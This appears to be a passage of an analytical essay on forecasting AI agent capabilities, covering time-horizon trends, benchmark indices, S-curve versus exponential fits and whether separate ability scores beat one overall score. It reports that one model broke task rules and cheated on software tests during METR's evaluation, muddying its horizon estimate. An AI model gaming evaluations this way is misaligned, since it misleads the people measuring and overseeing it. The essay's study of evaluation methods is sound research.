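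Researchers already use hierarchical models to reduce noise in the scores themselves. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, built HiBayES, a framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are common when a single agent run is expensive. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which two models truly differ, but one of the three tasks has very few questions. A standard resampling method gives a range of −0.059 to 0.0097 for the difference in average accuracy. This range includes zero, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the models might be equally good. A hierarchical model reduces the noise from the task with few questions.

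A serious drawback of pooling is that it can hide a lack of progress on one dimension. Suppose scores for reconciling conflicting information show no improvement, so that the dimension's own slope is 0, again with a standard error of 0.04. The pooled slope is 0.064 a month. If the ability stands at 50% now, the model forecasts 82% in two years. That may be right if the flat scores were due to chance. But if the ability really isn't improving, the forecast hides a weakness that could make whole tasks fail. A team that pools should therefore also publish the separate slopes, and collect more data on any dimension where the separate and pooled slopes differ.

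### Converting difficulty into working time

Even a well-fitted trend in an ability score can be hard to interpret, because few people know what a gain of one unit means. Liu and colleagues' BRIDGE method converts such a score into human working time.

The method starts with a table showing which AI models passed which tasks. The tasks include 170 from METR, which has human completion times for them, and tasks from four other benchmarks that cover software repair, machine learning, cybersecurity and office work. Only about half the cells have a result. An item response model with hierarchical priors estimates a difficulty for each task and a single ability for each AI model, all on the same scale.

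The researchers then take METR's tasks and compare estimated difficulty with the time people needed. The relationship is close to a straight line:

log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

The line accounts for 81% of the variation in log time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much working time. The researchers can use the slope and intercept to estimate a human time for any task in the table, including those nobody has timed.

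The same line converts a model's ability into a time horizon. A model's 50% horizon is the time a human needs for a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. For an 80% chance of success, the task's difficulty has to be lower by 1.39 divided by its discrimination. With a discrimination of 1, the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, so a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of roughly 40 minutes at 80%.

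Liu and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every six months, reaching roughly two hours for the strongest model in their data. Each doubling corresponds to 0.85 units of difficulty, so the best models' ability rose by about 1.7 units a year.

The conversion was tested by comparing its estimates with recorded times on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. For 92% of the tasks, the estimate was between half and twice the time the first human team or player took. Two language models that estimated the times from the task descriptions put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently guessed too high. The test left out challenges that no model had solved, because their difficulty can't be reliably estimated from failures alone. Forecasters most want difficulty estimates for these tasks, because future agents may or may not be able to solve them.

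The six-month doubling is only partly independent support for METR's result, because BRIDGE uses METR's tasks and takes its time scale from METR's human completion times. Liu and colleagues regard it as independent. The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. BRIDGE ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch AI's index ranked Gemini 3 Pro higher. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because the two use different mixes of tests.

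BRIDGE gives each model one overall ability score, so it doesn't forecast separate dimensions. A team could apply the same conversion to tool use or persistence if it had enough timed tasks that depended mainly on that one dimension. Such tasks may be hard to find, because work that takes a person several hours tends to require many abilities.

### When there is no series to fit

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also describes progress ability by ability, but relies mainly on expert judgement. Its *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, published in February 2026, uses nine capability indicators, each with a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. It sets out four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the accelerating scenario, AI systems match or surpass people on most or all of the indicators. The table gives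 the levels for the other three scenarios, and its late-2024 ratings are also the 2030 levels in the stalled scenario.

| Indicator | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | 2030 if progress slows | 2030 if progress continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 |
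| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The scenario team set these levels by using research literature, interviews and expert review to decide how far each indicator might move. They couldn't fit trend lines because the scenarios start from a single round of ratings, which gives only one point per indicator. Those ratings were also out of date by the time the scenarios came out. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, they cover systems released up to the end of 2024 and leave reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 for the next edition.

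The team extrapolated trends as a supplement, using METR's estimates of time horizons for different kinds of work. The results show how fragile separate extrapolations can be. In the stalled scenario, horizons double to four hours for software engineering and three minutes for using a computer through its screen. If current doubling rates continue to mid-2030, software engineering reaches 24 days and computer use passes a month. Computer use starts far behind but overtakes software engineering because its estimated doubling time is shorter. It would need at least a dozen doublings in about five years, so a small error in that doubling time would change the forecast greatly. A hierarchical fit would pull the two rates closer together, and might well leave software engineering ahead.

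Experts can also allow for changes that don't appear in past trends. The main scenarios assume that abilities keep improving at roughly their present relative rates, but each has variants in which one or more abilities depart from this pattern. In "Forgetful AI", for example, progress continues in most areas while memory and learning lag behind. A forecaster using only fitted lines would have no reason to consider this scenario unless progress on memory had already started to slow.

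The OECD paper assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, and the experts it consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress. The scenarios range from a plateau at 2025 levels to systems that surpass people at most things, which makes them useful for checking whether a policy would work in very different futures but nearly impossible to check for accuracy afterwards. Apollo Research's forecasts gave a benchmark, a date and a percentage, so anyone can compare them with what happened.

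## What must stay true for the trends to continue?

A forecaster who extends a fitted line assumes that five things will stay the same: how people measure scores, the shape of the curve, the pace of progress, the mix of abilities that companies train for, and the list of abilities that matter. The measurement methods and the pace have both changed since 2024. When one of these assumptions fails, there are often some warning signs in the data.

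### The measurement stays the same

A change in elicitation can look like progress. In results from 2024, the same model scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, with a simple set-up and about 62% with a heavily tuned one. The tuning raised the log-odds of the score by 1.2, which equals about 14 months of progress at the rate of 0.084 a month in the earlier example of a frontier rising from 50% to 82%.

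Scoring rules can matter even more. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model broke task rules more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent set-up, and the result depended on how METR scored the runs where it did so.

| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
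| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge a single model, but a forecaster can't count the judgement as evidence that the trend continued, because METR used the trend to reach it.

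The test can also change. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 by adding 73 tasks and removing 15. It also revised the definitions or human completion times of 53 others. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Estimated growth then rose from about 3.3 times a year to about 10, according to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*. The new tasks were probably not the only cause, since METR had already noted that progress might have sped up in 2024.

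Errors in the human working times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for people who failed a task and for times based on only a few attempts. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same.

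The slope would be wrong if the errors grew with difficulty. For example, if the most skilled people did the hardest tasks, they would finish them faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have, so METR would understate the newest models' horizons and the rate of growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

A team can check its measurements by retesting one or two old models whenever it changes the prompts, tasks or scoring rules. If an old model's score moves by more than chance would explain, the measurement has changed and the team has to rescore the series. The team can also score each new model under two or three defensible rules. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were too far apart to extend the trend safely from any one of them.

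### The curve keeps its shape

METR's trend line assumes that horizons grow exponentially. Such growth has to end at some point, and researchers disagree about whether the data already show it ending. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. They took the horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted an S-curve:

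horizon = γ × logistic(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

Here *γ* is the ceiling, and the two *δ* values set how steep the curve is and when it rises. The horizon grows almost exponentially at first, gains the most hours per month at the inflection point, when it is half the ceiling, and then levels off. METR had also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future, whereas Ge and colleagues found one that had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

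The S-curve from Ge and colleagues had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues chose it to minimise that error, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Missing by a factor of two counts equally for short and long horizons on the logarithmic scale, but on the plain scale the few longest horizons account for almost all of the error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable.

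They also offered a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model, two components multiply:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

*Base* is the ability a model gets mainly from its size and training data. *Reasoning* is the additional ability a reasoning model gains from its extra training, and it is zero for other models. Each component follows its own S-curve. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

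When components multiply, their growth rates roughly add. If base ability and reasoning each grow by 5% a month, the horizon grows by about 10% a month. Once base ability levels off, the horizon grows by 5%, and once reasoning levels off too, it stops growing. Ge and colleagues proved a general version of this for any number of evenly spaced S-curves. Growth is exponential until the first component reaches its inflection point, slows as each of the others reaches its own, and ends after the last. Breakthroughs can keep it going by adding components. The overall trend may therefore look steady even after some components have levelled off, which is a reason to track them separately.

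The evidence for this model is thin, because it has many parameters for 15 data points and the researchers judged its fit on the same points they had fitted it to. They presented the plateau as a possibility, said that continued exponential growth was also plausible, and mainly wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve). He agrees that every exponential ends eventually, but argues that this tells a forecaster nothing about when. Forecasters of solar power, for example, expected installations to level off year after year while they kept growing. If people understand what drives a trend, they should model that. If they don't, Alexander suggests Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. For a trend that has lasted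 *T* years, the version he uses gives

chance of lasting at least *t* more years = T / (T + t)

If we count from 2019, *T* is 7. The trend then has a 50% chance of lasting at least another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date, which by Alexander's reasoning is the last time the trend changed shape. If reasoning models changed it in late 2024, *T* is about 2, and the chance of another change within two years is about 50%. That change could as easily be a speed-up as a slowdown.

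Later models have gone well past the single S-curve. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the longest horizon rose from about 40 minutes to just over two hours between January and August 2025. A curve that reaches half its height in June 2025 therefore can't have a ceiling much above four hours. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, put the longest horizon at 12 hours by early 2026, which was METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The blog post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives the estimate's 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the low end is above the ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, reached at least 16 hours. METR had revised its tasks in the meantime, but the revision is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

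The two-part model is harder to rule out because it allowed for reasoning to keep improving into 2026. No general plateau had appeared by November 2026, when METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

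A forecaster doesn't have to wait for a plateau to detect an S-curve. On such a curve,

growth rate = initial rate × (1 − horizon / ceiling)

At the inflection point of a logistic curve, the growth rate has already halved, so a doubling that used to take seven months takes fourteen. A doubling time that lengthens over several record-setting models would be a warning sign. METR's estimate of the doubling time had instead shortened from seven months to about four by 2026.

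This check becomes unreliable as a test nears saturation. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that apparent acceleration may then be a statistical artifact. An interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6 is a sign that the test can no longer show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. METR's November update added much longer tasks.

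### The pace holds steady

Even if the curve has the right shape, its slope can change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such changes in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a mathematics benchmark index, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and backtested them on the next six months of scores, adding one observation at a time to the older data.

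Progress had sped up on the first three measures. The best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The finding held for four ways of choosing the data, including one that kept more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact rate. On WeirdML a single straight line did best, but the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change.

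Suppose an ability score is 0, 1, 2 and 4.5 in four successive years. A straight line fitted to all four points predicts a score of about 7 two years later. If the newest pace continues, the score will be 9.5. If the last gain was a one-off jump and the old pace returns, it will be 6.5. Four points aren't enough to tell which of these will happen.

Later evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR researchers spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic had made about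 two years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. METR judged more broadly that the pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered that number very uncertain. Anthropic staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and made few contributions entirely on its own. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this estimate little weight because people answered with little thought, and because making individuals faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

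The AECI figure is public, but outsiders can't check much of the explanation for it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster.

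The figure also may not apply more widely. METR warned that AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that much of the acceleration visible in public data came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. A company that is catching up improves faster than the frontier. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. That could be partly compatible with METR's explanation, because the cost of running AI research assistants is an input.

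The measured pace also depends on which models are included. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that develops its own successors) that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. A forecaster who sees only released models may therefore detect a change of pace months late.

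The step at Mythos may also have been temporary. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have used unusually large amounts of compute for it, so later models could return to a slower pace. *METR Time Horizons* gives a related reason to expect a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, began as a small part of the compute budget. A company that raises this part from 1% to 50% of a fixed budget does fifty times as much of that training, but it can't repeat the increase. METR's findings show no sign of this slowdown at Anthropic as of October 2026.

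To spot a change of pace, a forecaster can compare each new score with the prediction made before the model's release. If the pace is unchanged and the errors are independent, five scores in a row will beat their predictions only about 3% of the time. Such a run is a good reason to fit a second line from the suspected break. The forecaster needs several more releases to tell a one-off jump from a steeper slope, because a jump raises every later forecast by the same amount, while a steeper slope raises forecasts by more each year.

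### Companies keep training for the same mix of abilities

An ability tends to improve faster when companies train for it more, so each component trend partly reflects what they chose to work on. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, as it can with a mathematical answer or a program that has to pass tests. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

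Progress has been uneven, as this would suggest. Bengio and colleagues reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with checkable answers, rose from about 5% to 25% during the first ten months of 2025. The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study also came mainly from programming and mathematics, which companies had deliberately targeted. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent training had not focused on such conditions.

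METR's November 2026 update included tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. These results fit the idea that training has favoured checkable work, but they don't prove it, because the judgement tasks may simply be harder.

If companies shifted training from coding to judgement, progress in coding might slow while judgement improved faster. A forecaster using the old slopes would then overestimate coding and underestimate judgement. A hierarchical model might do no better, since its estimate of how slopes vary would come from the old mix of training. A warning sign is one trend steepening and another flattening at the same release. If this happens in one company's models but not in its rivals', a change in that company's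 training is a likely cause.

Companies can also train for the test, which raises the score more than the ability it is meant to measure. Bengio and colleagues note that developers sometimes do this in ways that carry over poorly to real use. Forecasting AI Futures suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own capability scores compared with Epoch AI's independent ones. Although this is only a suspicion, it is a reason to keep developers' figures and independent ones in separate series.

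Scores for separate dimensions may be especially easy to train for. Suppose a team measures goal persistence by counting how often an agent tries again after a failure. A developer could raise the score by rewarding every new attempt, even if the agent kept repeating the same useless command. The team could detect this with a private set of tasks that measures persistence in another way. If the public score rose from 60% to 80% between releases while the private score rose from 58% to 63%, most of the public gain would probably be specific to the public test.

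### The list of abilities is complete

A forecaster can get every trend right and still miss an important ability that they weren't tracking. In Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Ege Erdil cites a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table left out question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which were among AI's most prominent abilities by 2025. A forecaster could not have predicted these from trends in the abilities it listed.

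Erdil argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do with some minimal competence. It fails for tasks that AI can't do at all or does very badly, because there is no useful trend to extend. Benchmark scores rarely rise in a straight line, so a straight line through scores near zero might wrongly put success decades or centuries away.

Suppose an agent fails all 30 attempts at a task. Its true success rate could be 10%, since an agent with that rate would fail all 30 about 4% of the time, or it could be far lower. Even if the forecaster somehow knew that the log-odds would rise by 0.084 a month, the wait for a 50% success rate would vary greatly:

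| True success rate now | Time until it reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26 months |
| 1% | 55 months |
| 0.1% | 82 months |

In practice the forecaster doesn't know the slope either. For example, the scores on METR's task of designing useful tests are all zero, so there is no rate of improvement to extrapolate.

For such tasks, Erdil would start from the human brain, which shows that a system with its resources can do them. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 over a person's first 30 years. AI developers can already match both figures, and on most tasks they have as much training data as a person sees in a lifetime. They lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil estimates that finding one would take at most 10^45 operations, the physical limit on the computation that evolution could have used.

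He then treats every tenfold increase in computing between today's total and that limit as equally likely to succeed. The high end of his estimate for all computing so far is 10^30 operations, which leaves 15 tenfold steps. He expects three of them by 2030, which gives a 3/15, or 20%, chance of success by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be higher because AI developers have advantages that evolution lacked.

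The calculation is rough, and it assumes an equal spread of probability for convenience, with no data to support it. It covers human-level AI as a whole, so it can't give a date for one ability such as research judgement. But it gives forecasters a reason not to assume that an ability scoring zero today will still score zero in 2030.

Erdil mainly worries that forecasters will underestimate AI because they overlook abilities that have yet to appear. For agents, an incomplete list of abilities can also cause overestimates. If research requires good judgement about which questions to pursue, and the list covers only coding, tool use and persistence, then the predicted date for a capable AI researcher may be too early.

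The team can find early signs of either case in transcripts. When reviewers put more and more failures under "other", agents are probably failing for reasons the list doesn't cover, and the team should look for a missing dimension. When agents have always scored zero on an ability and then succeed at several different tasks that need it, a trend may be starting. The team can start recording it, but needs several more releases before it can fit a line.

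## Do separate scores tell a forecaster more than one overall score?

Tracking five abilities takes more work than tracking one overall score, and each extra trend adds its own errors. The extra work is worthwhile only if the trends differ enough to change the forecast. On published benchmarks, models that score well on one ability have mostly scored well on the others, so it is hard to forecast better with separate scores than with a single one.

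### Most tests agree about which models are better

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks two at a time, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. Correlations were only a little higher between benchmarks in the same category (0.79) than between benchmarks in different categories (0.68).

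Principal component analysis shows how much of the variation in many scores a single number can capture. On a chart with one axis for each benchmark and one point for each model, it finds the straight line along which the models differ most. A model's position on that line is its score on the first principal component, a weighted sum of its benchmark scores. The second component is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. If scores on two tests always rise together, the first component captures all the variation. If the tests are unrelated and their scores are equally spread out, it captures only half, and a forecaster needs both scores.

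*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 language models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other abilities. In a principal component analysis of the scores, the first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all the tests, while the other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming.

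Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used only benchmarks created since 2023 and found that the first component captured about half the variation in scores. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models and tests were different and Epoch AI had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models. The other half may contain little that a forecaster can use. When Epoch AI compared the remaining components with those from random data, only the second was larger than chance would produce, and only slightly.

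In Apollo Research's backtest, predictions that used a general score (the first principal component) as an intermediate step beat those made from release dates alone.

### How the ECI joins old tests to new ones

A single score also makes it easier to build a long series. Most tests saturate within a few years, but the ECI gets around this by linking tests through the models that took more than one of them. The formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* resembles item response theory, but applies to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

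predicted score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The slope corresponds to an item's discrimination. In the example below, both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| New | not tested | 73% | 3 |

The middle model scores 73% on the easy test, so its capability is 1. It scores 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 2. The new model scores 73% on the hard test, so its capability is 3. The forecaster can therefore put the old and new models on one scale, even though they have no test in common.

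The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs were missing. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In the series it published in September 2026, the highest score rises from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The current trend line reaches 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176.

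The capability score also tracks METR's time horizons. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less accurately than guessing the average for every model would have, even though METR's tasks also include a lot of software work. A broad score can therefore predict horizons better than a test that looks more relevant.

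The index still depends on which benchmarks go into it. Splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight without adding information. The newest benchmarks probably also get difficulty ratings that are too high, because most recorded scores on them are close to zero.

### What one score leaves out

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is small, but it matters for predicting agent capability. It gives positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer or does simulated office work, and negative weight to tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. A forecaster who used only the general component would have underestimated these models on agent tasks and overestimated them on vision.

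Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software engineering, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then recalculates a model's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model that scores 160 overall. Epoch AI added 34 benchmarks for the cybersecurity version because the general index contains almost none in that field.

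Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) used these versions to compare Anthropic's models. The models' advantage in software has lasted through most generations. Their weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since the math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within one point of their overall index scores.

The domain versions can't serve as component trends because they can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than software. Suppose the frontier's score on a mathematics test rises from 20% to 80% while the general index rises 14 points. The slope fitted for that test would then make the gain correspond to about 14 points. If the same gain had taken half as long, the general index would have risen only 7 points, and the fitted slope would have been steeper, making the gain correspond to 7. Mathematics would seem to keep pace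 with the general index in both cases. The domain versions can show that one company's models have gained on the others in a field, or that a single release has jumped ahead.

To find a real trend in a single capability, a forecaster needs a scale that doesn't depend on the general index. ADeLe's written demand levels are one such scale, but they don't cover abilities specific to agents.

### How many scores do the data support?

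*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures behind the results of more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. The paper fitted each structure to samples of questions and measured its error on results left out of the fit. It also calculated a standard measure of misfit, which shows how poorly a structure reproduces the correlations between questions. Lower values are better in both columns.

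| Assumed structure | Error on left-out results | Misfit |
|---|---|---|
| General ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Unrelated abilities, one for each benchmark | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| One general ability | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| General ability that acts through benchmark abilities | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| General ability plus correlated benchmark abilities | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Correlated benchmark abilities | 0.35 | 0.05 |

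The structure that predicts best combines a general ability with a separate ability for each benchmark, but a single general ability predicts almost as well. The structure that fits the data most closely is among the worst predictors because it is flexible enough to fit noise. A forecaster with only a dozen releases would find it even harder to avoid fitting noise.

Treating abilities as unrelated predicts left-out results well, probably because a model's other answers on the same benchmark are good predictors of the missing ones. The high misfit of this approach shows that it does not account for what the benchmarks have in common. The 4,000 models also provide less evidence than their number suggests, since many are modified copies of a few originals.

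These results support starting with a general score and adding a few others for abilities whose scores clearly diverge from it. But the extra abilities in the best structure are specific to benchmarks, and may partly reflect a test's format or wording. They don't show that forecasters should track separate trends for goal persistence or tool use.

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, went further and forecast several skills. Their method predicts how well a large model will do from its size, the amount of text in its training (counted in tokens, or pieces of words) and the results of smaller models in its family. In simplified form, it uses two equations:

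log-odds of a benchmark score = constant + sum of (weight × skill)

skill = family efficiency + a × log(size) + b × log(tokens) + c × log(size) × log(tokens)

Each skill has its own *a*, *b* and *c*, and only the efficiency differs between families. Results from one small model are enough to estimate a family's efficiency. The researchers tested the method on 12 benchmarks by leaving out one family at a time. Its errors were similar to or lower than those of an alternative that also used size and tokens. This supports forecasting through a few shared skills, at least for question-answering tests and models whose size and training data are public.

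The underlying skills are harder to identify. Suppose the log-odds of success on two tests both rise from 0 to 1. One analyst says the first test measures skill A and the second measures A plus B, so A has risen by 1 and B hasn't changed. Another analyst agrees about the first test but says the second measures a single skill, C, so A and C have each risen by 1. Both descriptions fit the scores perfectly, but only the first includes a skill that has stalled.

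Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that the scores alone don't determine a unique set of skills, so after fitting the model they choose the set that is easiest to interpret. Their choice doesn't affect the predicted benchmark scores, but a forecaster who publishes a trend for "reasoning" should check whether the trend holds under another reasonable choice.

### Component weights don't show what a task needs

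The proposal to forecast by dimension includes combining the scores with principal component weights, which don't depend on what a task requires. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on tool use, and 10%, 12% and 14% on reconciling conflicting information. In the first component, tool use has ten times the weight of reconciling conflicting information because its scores are ten times as spread out. Rescaling both sets of scores to the same spread would make the weights equal, but they still wouldn't be based on what a task requires.

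Estimating the weights from results on the task itself is better. Ruan and colleagues did this for two agent benchmarks and accurately predicted GPT-4's performance from the results of weaker models. They found that programming ability drove performance on these benchmarks, although the component that mainly reflects programming accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between models. A forecaster who dropped the small components would have lost useful information about agents.

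This approach also can't show how much the ability to reconcile information matters if every model is about equally bad at it. To help find out, a team in the example of the faulty date export could correct the outdated comment, run the same agents again, and see how many more repairs succeed.

### The best score on every dimension may belong to no model

The highest score on each dimension may come from a different model. Suppose model A scores 80% in coding and 60% in mathematics, and model B scores the reverse. A chart of the highest score in each subject shows 80% for both. If a job requires at least 75% in each, a reader of the chart might conclude that AI can already do it, but neither model can. If both models gain 10 points a year in their weaker subject, they will reach 75% in both subjects after a year and a half.

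The trend lines through ADeLe scores carry this risk, because the analysts picked record-holders separately in each group of abilities. A forecaster can avoid it by keeping each model's scores together and projecting a whole profile for each leading company. For recent Claude models, the gap in mathematics is too small to matter much. One point on the ECI corresponds to less than a month of frontier progress at the current rate of 14 points a year.

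The combined profile is sometimes realistic. A company could build a system that sends mathematical work to model B and coding to model A. That works when a job divides neatly into parts, but it is hard to see how adding another model would make an agent that gives up too early more persistent.

### Forecasting a total from its parts

Economists face a similar choice with inflation, which is a weighted average of many price changes. They can extrapolate the total, or forecast each part and combine the results. Hendry and Hubrich (2011), in *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*, propose another method, which is to forecast the total directly but include data on the parts in the equation. For an agent, that might be

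next success rate = a + b × current success rate + c × tool-use score + d × persistence score

In *Forecasting Aggregates by Disaggregates*, Hubrich and Hendry (2005) explain that this method should be the most accurate in theory because it uses the most information. In practice, forecasters have limited data and may choose the wrong equation. For example, a team with five ability scores and twelve releases would have to estimate seven coefficients from only eleven pairs of current and next success rates. Hubrich and Hendry suggest selecting a few of the variables or combining them into a smaller number. Their simulations and tests on US inflation before and after 1984 supported their theoretical results.

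Separate scores help a forecaster most when they are about to move differently from the overall score. Suppose half the items on a test are easy and half are hard. Over three years, the score on the easy half rises from 60% to 80% to 98%, while the score on the hard half stays at 4%. The overall score rises from 32% to 42% to 51%, and a straight line predicts about 61% next year. But the easy half can rise only 2 more points, so the overall score can't exceed 52% unless agents start to pass more of the hard items.

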